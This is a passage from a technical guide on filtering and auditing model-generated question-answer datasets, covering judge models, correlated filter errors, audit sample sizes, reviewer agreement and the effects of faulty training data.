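| The answer is faithful to the page | 53% | 76% |
| Average quality of the answer, out of 5 | 3.48 | 4.58 |

Questions became much more relevant, although none of the filters tested relevance directly. Irrelevant questions probably tend to come with answers that the page doesn't support or that read badly, and the filters removed those questions for that reason. Clarity rose by only four points, which could be chance with samples of this size. A third of the questions were still unclear because none of the filters looked for ambiguity.

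The most important result for builders is that people judged 24% of the answers unfaithful even after an entailment filter. Annotators said that many of these cases were subtle, and some of the added details were true, so fewer than 24% of the answers were false. Still, anyone who knew only that every pair had passed an entailment check would have expected far fewer unfaithful answers.

Part of the project's other evidence is less independent. Yehudai and colleagues compared models trained on 10,000 filtered, generated pairs with models trained on the same number of human-written examples. The models trained on generated pairs did as well or better on most measures, but two of those measures were the reward model and entailment scores that had been used to filter the data. Those scores naturally favour models trained on data selected with them.

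The project's strongest selling point was its low cost. Generating 300,000 examples at a few cents per model call would cost $6,000 to $12,000, while commissioning them from experts at $4.45 per question would cost over $1.3 million. Generating ten examples took less than a minute. The generation estimate leaves out rejected pairs, so the cost of each usable pair is the cost of generating one divided by the yield. If a pair costs 3 cents to generate and the yield is 50%, each usable pair costs 6 cents before the cost of the filters, which is still about one-seventieth of the price of an expert's question.

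### Judge models

A judge model is a general language model prompted to grade question-answer pairs. The builder gives it the page, the question, the answer and a list of criteria, and it returns a score for each criterion. Judges are the most flexible filters because they can check for almost any fault a person can describe. But they can make the same mistakes as the generator, and their scores mean little until someone has compared them with human ratings.

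*DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) compares an automatic judge with human raters in unusual detail. The paper generates question-answer pairs from Russian news to test systems that search for documents and answer from them. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model called POLLUX, rates each pair from 0 to 2 on eight criteria, and a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a pass. More than three people also rated each of 532 random examples, and an example passed if at least half of them approved.

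| Criterion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Question is well written | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Question is clear | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Question sounds natural | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Article contains the answer | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Question depends on the article | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Answer is correct | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Answer is the only one the article supports | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Answer is well written | 0.91 | 0.97 |

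Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, and recall is the share of people's passes that the judge also passed. People usually agreed with the judge's passes, but the judge rejected 18% of the answers that people considered correct and almost half of the questions they considered natural. Chernogorskii and colleagues accept these losses because generating more questions is easy and they need only 150 of each type.

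High precision can be misleading because it depends on how many pairs were good before filtering. For correct answers, the judge's precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.82. With those figures, it caught about 83% of the wrong answers if 80% of all answers were correct before filtering, but only 18% if 95% were correct, which is no better than discarding 18% of the pairs at random. To work out how well a judge catches errors, a builder also needs to know what share of all the pairs was rejected by people.

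Adding criteria also lowers the yield quickly. If a builder required a pass on all eight criteria and the judge's mistakes on them were independent, only about 13% of the pairs that people considered good in every respect would be kept. The mistakes probably overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but the naturalness criterion alone would still remove almost half of these good pairs. It makes sense to drop any criterion that doesn't matter for the dataset's purpose.

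A rise in the judge's own scores is weak evidence that filtering worked, because removing low scorers always raises the average, whatever the scores measure. In *EvalQAG* (Soni, Rupapara and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote 307,704 pairs from American renewable energy policies. Qwen3-8B then scored each pair from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, groundedness (support from the text), relevance to users and clarity of intent. Merging near-identical questions left 266,788 pairs, and then removing low scorers left 159,069. The average score rose from 8.32 to 9.06. Relevance rose most, from 6.70 to 8.46, while groundedness rose only from 8.76 to 8.96, so the filter seems to have removed many more questions of little relevance to users than unsupported answers.

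The human check on 100 of these pairs is better evidence. Agreement with the judge was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The published formula for the answer score adds three ratings and divides by two, so an answer rated only 5, 5 and 4 would reach the required 7. The divisor was probably meant to be three, and anyone copying the method should correct it.

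A judge can also combine grading with a round trip. For *BioGraphletQA* (2026), Jonker, Martins and Matos used a model to write medical questions from small groups of linked entities in a database. Their judge model checks whether each question makes sense, answers it from its own medical knowledge, and then decides whether the stored answer is valid. This tests correctness more than faithfulness. The filter kept 119,856 of 264,373 pairs (45%). For another 17,101 pairs, the judge's output was unreadable JSON. A builder should rerun failures like these, since the pairs themselves may be fine.

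A medical expert on the team then rated 106 pairs without knowing which the filter had accepted. The rejected pairs scored clearly lower. All of the accepted questions were scientifically valid, and 92% of the accepted answers scored at least 3 out of 5 for validity. But only 76% of the accepted answers scored at least 3 on every criterion, and the most common problem was their level of specificity. These ratings come from a single expert who helped to build the dataset, and another expert might have rated the pairs differently.

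### Questions that don't need the page

A filter can also remove questions that a model answers correctly without seeing the page. Chernogorskii and colleagues gave each question to two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and dropped it if a model could answer from memory. This is sensible for a test of document search, because a system could otherwise score well without reading any documents. It makes less sense for general training data, since a builder may want a small model to learn common facts.

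If some stored answers are wrong, the filter can raise the error rate. A model that gives the correct year for the lighthouse's opening, 1847, will not match the stored answer, 1874, so the program will treat the question as hard and keep it. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs are wrong, and the models can answer 30% of the good questions and match none of the wrong answers. The filter removes 24 good pairs and no wrong ones, and the error rate rises from 20% to 26%. Builders should therefore check correctness before or after this step and closely review questions on which strong models agree with each other but not with the stored answer.

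Yes-or-no questions cause the opposite problem. A model that guesses will be right about half the time, so the filter will discard many questions that do need the page. Asking the model each question several times, or asking for its reason as well, would reduce these mistakes.

### Filters that make the same mistakes

The worked example showed that a second filter is worth much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens with judges that choose the better of two responses. They used five open models, each with two different prompts, to make ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

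*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which gives about 3.5 for these ten. Changing the prompt style made no difference to the correlation on the main dataset.

More accurate judges made more correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

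The table shows the effect of these correlations in the earlier example of 100,000 pairs, assuming the two filters' mistakes are equally correlated on good and faulty pairs.

| Correlation between the two filters' mistakes | Pairs kept | Faulty pairs kept | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,600 | 800 | 1.2% |
| 0.21 | 67,784 | 1,472 | 2.2% |
| 0.56 | 71,424 | 2,592 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 76,000 | 4,000 | 5.3% |

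Using a second judge from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found noticeably higher correlation between models that share a developer or architecture. It also supports the finding that more accurate models share more errors.

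The model that checks the pairs can also be related to the one that wrote them, even when their names differ. *D-SCoRE* (Zhou, Li and Liang, 2025) used Qwen3-8B to write pairs and DeepSeek-R1-7B to decide whether to keep, delete or fix them. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 is an older Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further.

Mixing strong and weak judges gives more independent judgments. The correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07, and adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote wasn't always more accurate. On one dataset it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On another, which covers the safety of responses, it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0%.

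Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make graded decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model, even when they had more time to reason. Some of those "errors" may reflect disagreement among human raters or unwritten conventions the raters followed, but the study couldn't separate these causes.

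These studies mostly cover grading in general, so a builder can't assume their correlations hold for question-answer pairs. A practical alternative is to have people label a few hundred pairs, run every candidate filter on them, and see which faulty pairs pass them all. If a cheap entailment model catches errors that an expensive judge misses, it makes a better second filter than another expensive judge. The labelled sample also protects against overconfidence when comparing two generators. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, counting every judge's vote as separate evidence made one system look significantly better, although a sounder test showed no significant difference.

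### When filtered data improves a model

Mathematical work on filtering asks when a model can learn something from generated data that contains errors. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a simple case in which every question has two possible answers and the supply of generated data is unlimited. Their result uses the two rates from the worked example, *φ* for good pairs kept and *ψ* for faulty pairs kept. Training succeeds completely if the original share of faulty pairs is below

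*p*\* = 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*),

and fails completely if it is above. Without a filter, *p*\* is 0.5. With the filter from the example, which keeps 90% of good pairs and 20% of faulty ones, it is 0.82.

In the formula, *p*\* is the point at which half of the surviving pairs are wrong. Below it, right answers outnumber wrong ones, and a model with unlimited data can learn the majority pattern. This reasoning doesn't apply to factual questions. If the only page about the lighthouse has the wrong date, the right answer is in the minority however many correct pairs about other subjects survive.

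On a numerical task, Feng and colleagues trained a new model on 10 million unfiltered outputs from an older model. The new model did worse than the older one, but perfect filtering nearly doubled its accuracy. They also tested filters on news summaries written by Llama 2. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but the Llama 2 summaries it selected were about as useful for training as random ones. Llama 2 was better at selecting from its own output, possibly because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. A stronger model is therefore not automatically a better filter, which is another reason to test a filter before using it on a whole dataset.

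Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, examined what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own filtered output. Suppose a model's estimates of the lighthouse's height are scattered around 28 metres, the true height is 31, and a filter accepts anything close to 32. The first few rounds help because filtering removes the wildest estimates and raises the average. But the estimates keep moving until they centre on 32. In the paper's model of the process, one round helps if it removes more random error than the filter's bias adds, but endless rounds always bring the estimates to the filter's centre, even if its bias was harmless at first.

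They saw a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. An image generator that began with 500 real images improved over 40 rounds of filtering and retraining, and nearly matched one trained on 60,000 real images. The filter had trained on those 60,000 images, so filtering added information that the generator lacked. With weaker filters, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data also improved and then got worse when each round used the same amount of data. Increasing the amount each round mostly avoided the decline.

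Most builders of question-answer datasets filter once, so the long-run result doesn't apply directly. It becomes relevant if they train a model on the pairs and use that model to write the next version with the same filter.

Repeated generation also runs out of new material. *NOVA* (2026) shows that if a filter always lets through the same share of bad items, these can eventually accumulate faster than new good ones. For example, a builder might generate 1,000 more pairs from pages already used many times. Of the 800 good pairs, 780 repeat earlier ones, and the filter keeps 18 of the 20 new ones. It also keeps 40 of the 200 faulty pairs. The dataset gains more than twice as many errors as new facts, even though the filter has not become less accurate. Builders should measure the yield of new correct pairs in each round and stop when it gets too low.

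### How strict to be

A stricter threshold gives a cleaner but smaller dataset. If the builder in the worked example tightens the filter until it removes 95% of the faulty pairs and half of the good ones, 41,000 pairs remain, of which 2.4% are faulty, instead of 76,000 with 5.3%. The stricter setting is clearly better for a test set of 1,000 questions, since 41,000 pairs are far more than enough, but the choice is less obvious for training.

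Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show that a stricter threshold can make a trained model worse even if the filter never misjudges an answer. They analyse a model that predicts numbers, with a filter that accepts a generated answer if it is within a distance *δ* of the truth. Developers often update only some of a model's parameters in fine-tuning to save computing. In that case, when the generated answers vary widely and the threshold is fairly tight, the random error in the trained model is roughly proportional to

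*sσδ*/*m* + *sσ*(*d* − *s*)/(*mnδ*).

Here *d* is the number of parameters, *s* the number that fine-tuning updates, *n* the number of real examples behind the original model, *m* the number of generated examples before filtering, and *σ* how widely the generated answers vary. Lowering *δ* shrinks the first term because the accepted answers are more accurate, but it increases the second because fewer examples remain to average out the errors caused by the parameters that can't change. The total is lowest when *δ* is around √((*d* − *s*)/*n*), so error falls and then rises as the filter gets stricter.

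If fine-tuning updates every parameter, *s* equals *d*, the second term disappears, and a tighter threshold keeps helping as long as enough examples remain. Strict filtering does little when the generated answers hardly vary, because the accepted answers are close to what the model would have predicted anyway.

Nobody can fill in this formula for a language model, and real filters misjudge answers. A builder can still test the trade-off by applying a loose, a medium and a strict threshold to the same 100,000 generated pairs, then fine-tuning a small model on each surviving set. The sets are left at their different sizes, because cutting them to the same size would hide the harm done by discarding pairs.

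## Human review: how many pairs to read and what the count shows

Some faulty pairs get past every filter. In an audit, people read a random sample of the surviving pairs and count the faulty ones to estimate how many got through.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

An error rate depends heavily on the definition of an error. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write question-answer pairs from web pages, and two people rated 110 of them. The reviewers found 98.2% of the answers acceptable, but only 90.9% free of invented content. Two answers were therefore faulty by the first measure and ten by the second, so the reviewers accepted at least eight answers that contained invented content.

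Partly correct answers cause the same problem. In *BharatSynthQA* (Naik, Sharma and Agarwal, 2026), three people each rated 200 generated pairs about Indian temples. They marked 61.3% of the answers fully correct, 22.8% partly correct and 15.8% incorrect. The error rate is 16% if partly correct answers count as correct and 39% if they count as errors.

Builders should therefore write down a rule, with examples from their own pages, before anyone starts reading. On the ferry page, for instance, they need to decide whether "Yes" is a fault when only under-fives with a paying adult travel free. A short practice round will show where the rule is unclear. *ListQA* ran two such rounds and left the practice pairs out of the final dataset.

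### Running the audit

1. Finish all the filtering, then have a program pick pairs at random. Reading the first 400 records won't do, because neighbouring records often come from the same website.
2. Show the reviewer the question alone and ask whether it makes sense. Then show the answer and the source page.
3. Have two people judge every pair without seeing each other's judgments or the filter's scores.
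4. Measure how often they agree, before they discuss anything.
5. Settle the disagreements by rereading the page, with a third person if necessary, and keep the original judgments.
6. Record the type of each fault, along with the pair's website, generator and prompt.

The sample should come from the filtered data because filters change the error rate, sometimes for the worse. Naik and colleagues drew their sample before a judge model discarded a quarter of the pairs. Only 61.3% of the ratings were "fully correct", so even if the judge had kept every fully correct pair, about 18% of the remaining pairs would have fallen short of that standard. They recommend a human audit of the remaining pairs.

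In *pdfQA* (Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 7,655 question-answer pairs from reports, research articles and books. Quality filters removed 20.4% of them. Another filter removed 4,108 questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the full document, which left 1,982 hard ones. Two people read 200 of these and found 88% entirely correct. The last filter probably raised the share of faulty pairs, as filters for hard questions tend to do. If every pair it removed was sound, the share rose from about 4% to 12%.

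Reviewers need the source text rather than a model's explanation of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers extracted from articles about threatened species. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation. People with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and were about as accurate. People with the explanations were also fast but caught fewer errors. The model was told to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might have done less harm.

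Irons and colleagues suggest that the full text may be safer for complicated answers. A matching paragraph can also leave out a condition stated elsewhere on the page.

If correctness matters as well as faithfulness, reviewers also have to check facts against other sources, which takes much longer. They could do this for a random subset of the sample and report the two error rates separately.

### Measuring agreement

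When most pairs are good, two careless reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of pairs on which the reviewers agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two reviewers of the generated pairs in *pdfQA* agreed on 93%, which sounds excellent, but kappa was only 0.53. If each passed about 92% of the pairs, they would agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85%, by chance.

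The published figures fit best if 88% is the share of pairs that both reviewers passed. In that case, they disagreed on about 7% of the pairs and both rejected 5%. The error rate in the sample would then be between 5% and 12%, depending on which reviewer was right about each disputed pair. Schimanski and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to subjective judgment. An audit report should give the number of disputed pairs as well as the final rate.

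It also helps to vary which reviewers read the same questions. *MisleadQA* split 150 questions among six reviewers so that each read 50 and shared ten with every other reviewer. This makes it easy to spot a reviewer who disagrees with all the others.

Reviewers agree much less about the type of a fault than about whether there is one. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of models on riddles from different cultures, agreement on whether an answer was right ranged from a kappa of 0.59 to 1.00 across most communities. For 13 types of error, kappa was at most 0.41, mostly because the guidelines left room for interpretation. Fensore and colleagues found only 28.6% agreement when reviewers sorted questions into narrow categories. A few broad fault types, each with its own repair, are probably enough for most audits.

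High agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) points out that well-known datasets contain many errors despite high agreement.

### How many pairs to read

A sample gives a range of plausible error rates. One good way to calculate it is the Wilson interval. If reviewers read *n* pairs and find that a share *p̂* are faulty, the ends of the interval are

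(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. If many people each audited the same dataset with a fresh sample, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The reviewers of WebInstruct found invented content in 5 of 50 rewritten pairs, so *p̂* is 0.1 and *n* is 50. The formula gives

(0.1 + 0.038 ± 0.092) / 1.077,

or about 4% to 21%. Klie and colleagues prefer the slightly wider Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives 3% to 22%. They warn against the simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), because it works badly for low error rates. With no faults in the sample, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, however few pairs anyone has read.

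The simple formula is still useful for planning. To measure an expected rate *p* to within a margin *m*, reviewers need to read about

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

pairs. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or 385 pairs. At three minutes a pair, two reviewers would need about 39 hours in total. A margin of 1 point would take 3,458 pairs.

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so a sample of 385 is as informative about a billion pairs as about a million. Dataset size matters only when the sample is a large part of the whole, and Klie and colleagues recommend a more exact calculation once the sample reaches about 10% of the dataset.

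A dataset can contain faulty pairs even if a reviewer finds none in a sample. If 1% of pairs are faulty, the chance of reading 300 without finding one is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 1%, or nearly 100,000 faulty pairs in ten million.

Few published datasets come with an estimated error rate. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed datasets that people had labelled and found that only 18% of the publications gave one, nearly always from a sample too small to be reliable.

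The audit of *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) has a different problem, which is that its reported figures disagree. *When2Call* tests whether a model chooses correctly between using a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather, asking the user for more information, and saying that it can't answer. Mixtral 8x22B wrote much of the data, and the team read about 10% of it, or 50 examples of each type. According to the appendix, 94% of the answers and 82% of the questions were sound, but another part of the paper gives 92% for the questions. The table of results lists 3 faults in 150 answers and 9 in 100 questions, so 98% and 91% were sound. The appendix's lower figures seem to describe only the worst type in each group, with 3 and 9 faults in 50.

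Here are the Wilson intervals for several audits, using the counts in the papers' results.

| Audit | Pairs or items read | Faults | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ListQA*, written by people | 481 | 8 | 0.8% to 3.2% |
| *MisleadQA* | 150 | 1 | 0.1% to 3.7% |
| Ross and colleagues, answers | 150 | 3 | 0.7% to 5.7% |
| Ross and colleagues, questions | 100 | 9 | 4.8% to 16.2% |
| Fensore and colleagues, invented content | 110 | 10 | 5.0% to 15.9% |
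| Schimanski and colleagues, generated pairs | 200 | 24 | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| Schimanski and colleagues, pairs written by people | 100 | 9 | 4.8% to 16.2% |

The last two rows come from the same project, which also filtered 22,866 human-written pairs from older datasets. One reviewer found 91% of a sample of those entirely correct, compared with 88% for the generated pairs. The intervals overlap so much that we can conclude almost nothing about whether people or GPT-4.1 wrote better pairs.

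When a builder only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough, Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that can halve the reading. For example, reviewers could read 134 pairs from each new batch and accept it if at most three are faulty. A batch with 1% faulty pairs would pass about 95% of the time, and one with 5% would pass about 9% of the time. The method doesn't measure the error rate, so the finished dataset still needs an ordinary audit.

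### Faults that come in clusters

Suppose a program garbled the tables on one website and all 10,000 pairs from that site are wrong. In a dataset of ten million, those pairs make up 0.1%. A random sample of 385 pairs has a 68% chance of containing none of them. If it contains just one, reviewers will see a single odd mistake and have no reason to suspect the website.

The remedy is to group the dataset by features such as topic, website, prompt, generator or passage length, and sample from each group. Taking ten pairs from each of the 50 largest websites would mean reading 500 pairs. If half of a website's pairs are faulty, its ten will almost certainly include at least one faulty pair. If a fifth are faulty, the chance is 89%. Small websites can be grouped by topic or by the software that produced their pages.

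*When2Call* shows that faults can be concentrated in one type of question. All nine faulty questions were among the 50 meant to be unanswerable with the available tools, and none were among the 50 that left out a necessary detail. An overall rate of 9% would have hidden that only one of the two prompts needed work.

Reading the same number of pairs from groups of different sizes distorts the overall error rate unless the builder weights the results by group size. Suppose encyclopedia pages supply 90% of the pairs and have a 2% error rate, while forums supply 10% and have a 30% error rate. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. Reading the same number from each and pooling the results would give 16%. Schimanski and colleagues read 50 generated pairs from each of four kinds of document, although sustainability reports supplied 40% of the final pairs. Their 88% could therefore be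 a little off for the dataset as a whole.

Faults can also cluster on particular pages, so reading several pairs from one page saves time but adds less information than reading pairs from different pages. If reviewers read five pairs from each of 77 pages, and faults on the same page have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for correlated judges shows that the 385 pairs give only as much information as 385 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 175 independent pairs. Picking pairs at random from millions of pages mostly avoids this problem.

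### What reviewers fail to notice

Reviewers miss errors, and researchers can measure how many by planting some. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed model-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, even though they were working in their own field.

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those images. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because a majority vote amplifies whatever most people do, including overlooking something. Reading question-answer pairs is a different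 task, but a reviewer who has just passed 30 good pairs in a row may well stop looking closely at dates.

In a second experiment, workers received regular feedback on practice images. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images contained one than when 20% did, which was the real share. However, balanced practice also tends to cause more false alarms. Someone running an audit could similarly give reviewers a practice set in which half the pairs are faulty.

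Planted faults also make it possible to correct the count. If reviewers catch a share *s* of real faults and wrongly reject a share *f* of good pairs, and they reject a share *q* of the sample, the best estimate of the true rate is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose reviewers reject 6% of the sampled pairs and catch 30 of 40 planted faults. If they never reject a good pair, the true share of faulty pairs is about 0.06 / 0.75, or 8%. If they reject 2% of good pairs, it is about 5.5%. Both estimates assume that reviewers catch real faults as often as planted ones, but planted faults may be easier to notice. The 6% must also exclude the planted pairs.

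Human reviewers can raise many false alarms. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 errors that crowd workers had marked in generated text and confirmed only 45.3% of them, although the workers had passed a qualification test. This is a good reason to settle disputes by going back to the page instead of counting every objection as a fault.

Fluent errors in specialist subjects are the hardest for ordinary reviewers to catch. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues developed their list of errors in answers about scientific papers, the scientists and a language-model specialist on the team described 49 kinds of problem. Both noted 20 of them, only the scientists noted 15, and only the specialist noted 14. The specialist wrote that one answer about testing a microphone array lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it had skipped the main test, from which the engineers had learned most of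 their lessons.

Pairs drawn from the whole web cover more subjects than any single expert can judge. As a compromise, general reviewers can read every pair, mark those they can't assess as "can't judge", and send them to someone who knows the subject. Medical, legal and scientific pairs should go to experts regardless, since general reviewers may not realise they can't judge them. The audit report should include the number of pairs nobody was qualified to check.

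### Models as assistants

A model can help reviewers find evidence, but showing them its verdict is risky. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts, using cases in which the model was unsure. When people saw only the evidence the model had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right and didn't change significantly when the verdict was wrong. Some other kinds of help led people to rely on the model too much, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

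*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to hard questions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and didn't improve significantly when it was wrong. People who saw a wrong answer adopted it more often than not.

Results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked court filings against legal requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than people or the model alone, and caught most of the model's mistakes. A sensible way to get some of this benefit is to have reviewers record their own judgment first, then show them the model's objections and let them reconsider.

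Models can't yet replace the reviewers. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) flagged 316 possible mistakes in published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, but it found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Using several models may not be enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), different models' combined reviews found only 56.7% of the errors planted in AI-generated work. If a model caught 60% of the faults in a dataset and raised no false alarms, a true error rate of 10% would look like 6%.

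Disagreement between models can help identify pairs that need extra review. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed about whether an answer was right in 27% of the cases that divided two judge models, 8.4 times the rate for the other cases. A builder could send such pairs to a third reviewer. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so people also need to read pairs on which the models agree. Pairs that a model flagged can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because they are more likely than average to be faulty.

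Once people have found the faults, a model can help sort them into groups. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) gave models 297 faulty outputs, each with a correct answer, and asked what had gone wrong. The strongest models matched the human explanation about two-thirds of the time, while one with 1.5 billion parameters matched it 31% of the time. Newer models should do better, but someone should still check a few examples from every group before changing a prompt based on the groupings.

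### Using the faults to improve the prompt

A small sample is enough while a builder is still developing the prompt, because it will usually reveal the most common faults. A fault that affects 10% of pairs has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 50. A fault that affects 1% has only a 39% chance, so the finished dataset needs a larger audit.

Ross and colleagues read early versions of the data, listed every kind of error they saw in a checklist, and revised the prompts after each reading. Many items on the checklist have a matching line in the final prompts. For example, the checklist includes follow-up questions that ask about the answer's format, and the prompt forbids them. None of the 50 follow-up questions in the last sample had that fault.

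The team had to change the process to fix some faults. For questions with a missing detail, a program chose which detail to leave out, so the model didn't have to interpret the tool's technical description. They report that the best results came from combining smaller steps like this with a detailed list of mistakes to avoid.

Each round needs a fresh sample, because a prompt revised to fix 50 particular examples will look better on those examples than on the rest of the data. The checklist should also have a space for new kinds of faults, since a new instruction can cause them.

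Adding a rule to the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The final prompt told Mixtral not to ask users to confirm information they had already given, but 3 of the 50 follow-up questions still did so. Ross and colleagues plan to add a judge model to catch the remaining faults.

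## What errors in the data do to a model trained on it

If an audit finds that 5% of the filtered pairs are faulty, whether that is acceptable depends on what the pairs are for. One faulty pair, for example, gives the lighthouse's opening year as 1874 instead of 1847.

| Use of the pair | Effect of the wrong year |
|---|---|
| Teaching a model to give short answers | Almost none, since 1874 is as short as 1847 |
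| Teaching a model to answer from a page in its prompt | None, since 1874 is the answer on the page |
| Teaching a model facts | The model may learn the wrong year |
| Grading other models | A model that answers 1847 loses a mark |

### Teaching a way of answering

A model can learn how to work through a problem almost as well from wrong solutions as from right ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 math problems. A program sorted them by final answer into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. The team then trained several models on only the right solutions or only the wrong ones. On five math benchmarks, the models trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones.

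Training one of the models on wrong solutions raised its accuracy on the training problems themselves by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 points for right solutions. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen. A long solution with one arithmetic slip still shows how to break a problem into steps, and the models had already learned much of the math in pretraining. However, the wrong solutions probably came more often from harder problems, and training on harder problems may have hidden some of the damage.

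*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that solutions with wrong final answers, written by a stronger model, can be better training data than solutions written by people. One proposed reason is that model-written text is closer to what the trained model would write. Having a model reword the human solutions also improved the results.

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), by contrast, reports that making half of the training examples wrong lowered accuracy by 12.0 points with one style of reasoning and 12.8 with another. The two projects used different training data, and neither explains the other's result. It would be unwise to assume that wrong reasoning is harmless without testing its effect on the model in question.

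A model can also score well while giving bad explanations. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on math problems paired with reasoning from unrelated ones still got 82% of familiar kinds of problem right, but never wrote a valid line of reasoning. Dataset builders who store an explanation with each answer should check the trained model's explanations as well as its final answers.

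All of these experiments used worked solutions. A pair whose whole answer is "1874" contains no sound steps to learn from, so the results provide little evidence about short factual answers.

### Training on half-corrupted data

In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) labelled four types of error in more ordinary question-answer data. They read 800 examples, 200 from each of four early model-written datasets, including Self-Instruct.

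| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomprehensible instruction | The task is to describe a photo, but there is no photo |
| Inconsistent input | The task is to find sentences that disprove a statement, but there are no sentences to choose from |
| Inconsistent output | The task is to list countries that share a border, and the answer is "(a)" |
| Incorrect output | The answer denies that keys could be on top of a car while their owners swim |

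Errors were more common in tasks with one right answer than in open-ended ones. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a poem can't be wrong the way a date can. In two of the datasets, nearly half the examples had an error.

To measure the effect on a model, the team corrupted half of the 10,000 examples it took from each of three datasets. The datasets were Dolly and Supernatural Instructions, which people wrote, and a cleaned version of Alpaca, which a model wrote. A program changed "True" to "False" and replaced numbers with random ones, and GPT-4 rewrote longer answers to make them wrong. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on the clean and corrupted versions and tested it on 1,000 tasks from another human-made collection.

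The model trained on corrupted Supernatural Instructions did worse than the one trained on the clean version. The written findings don't mention a drop for the other two datasets. Even if there was no drop, that would be weak evidence that the errors were harmless, because the scores measured how closely an answer resembled the stored one. For example, "The lighthouse opened in 1874" is false but could still score well, because it differs from the true sentence by only one word.

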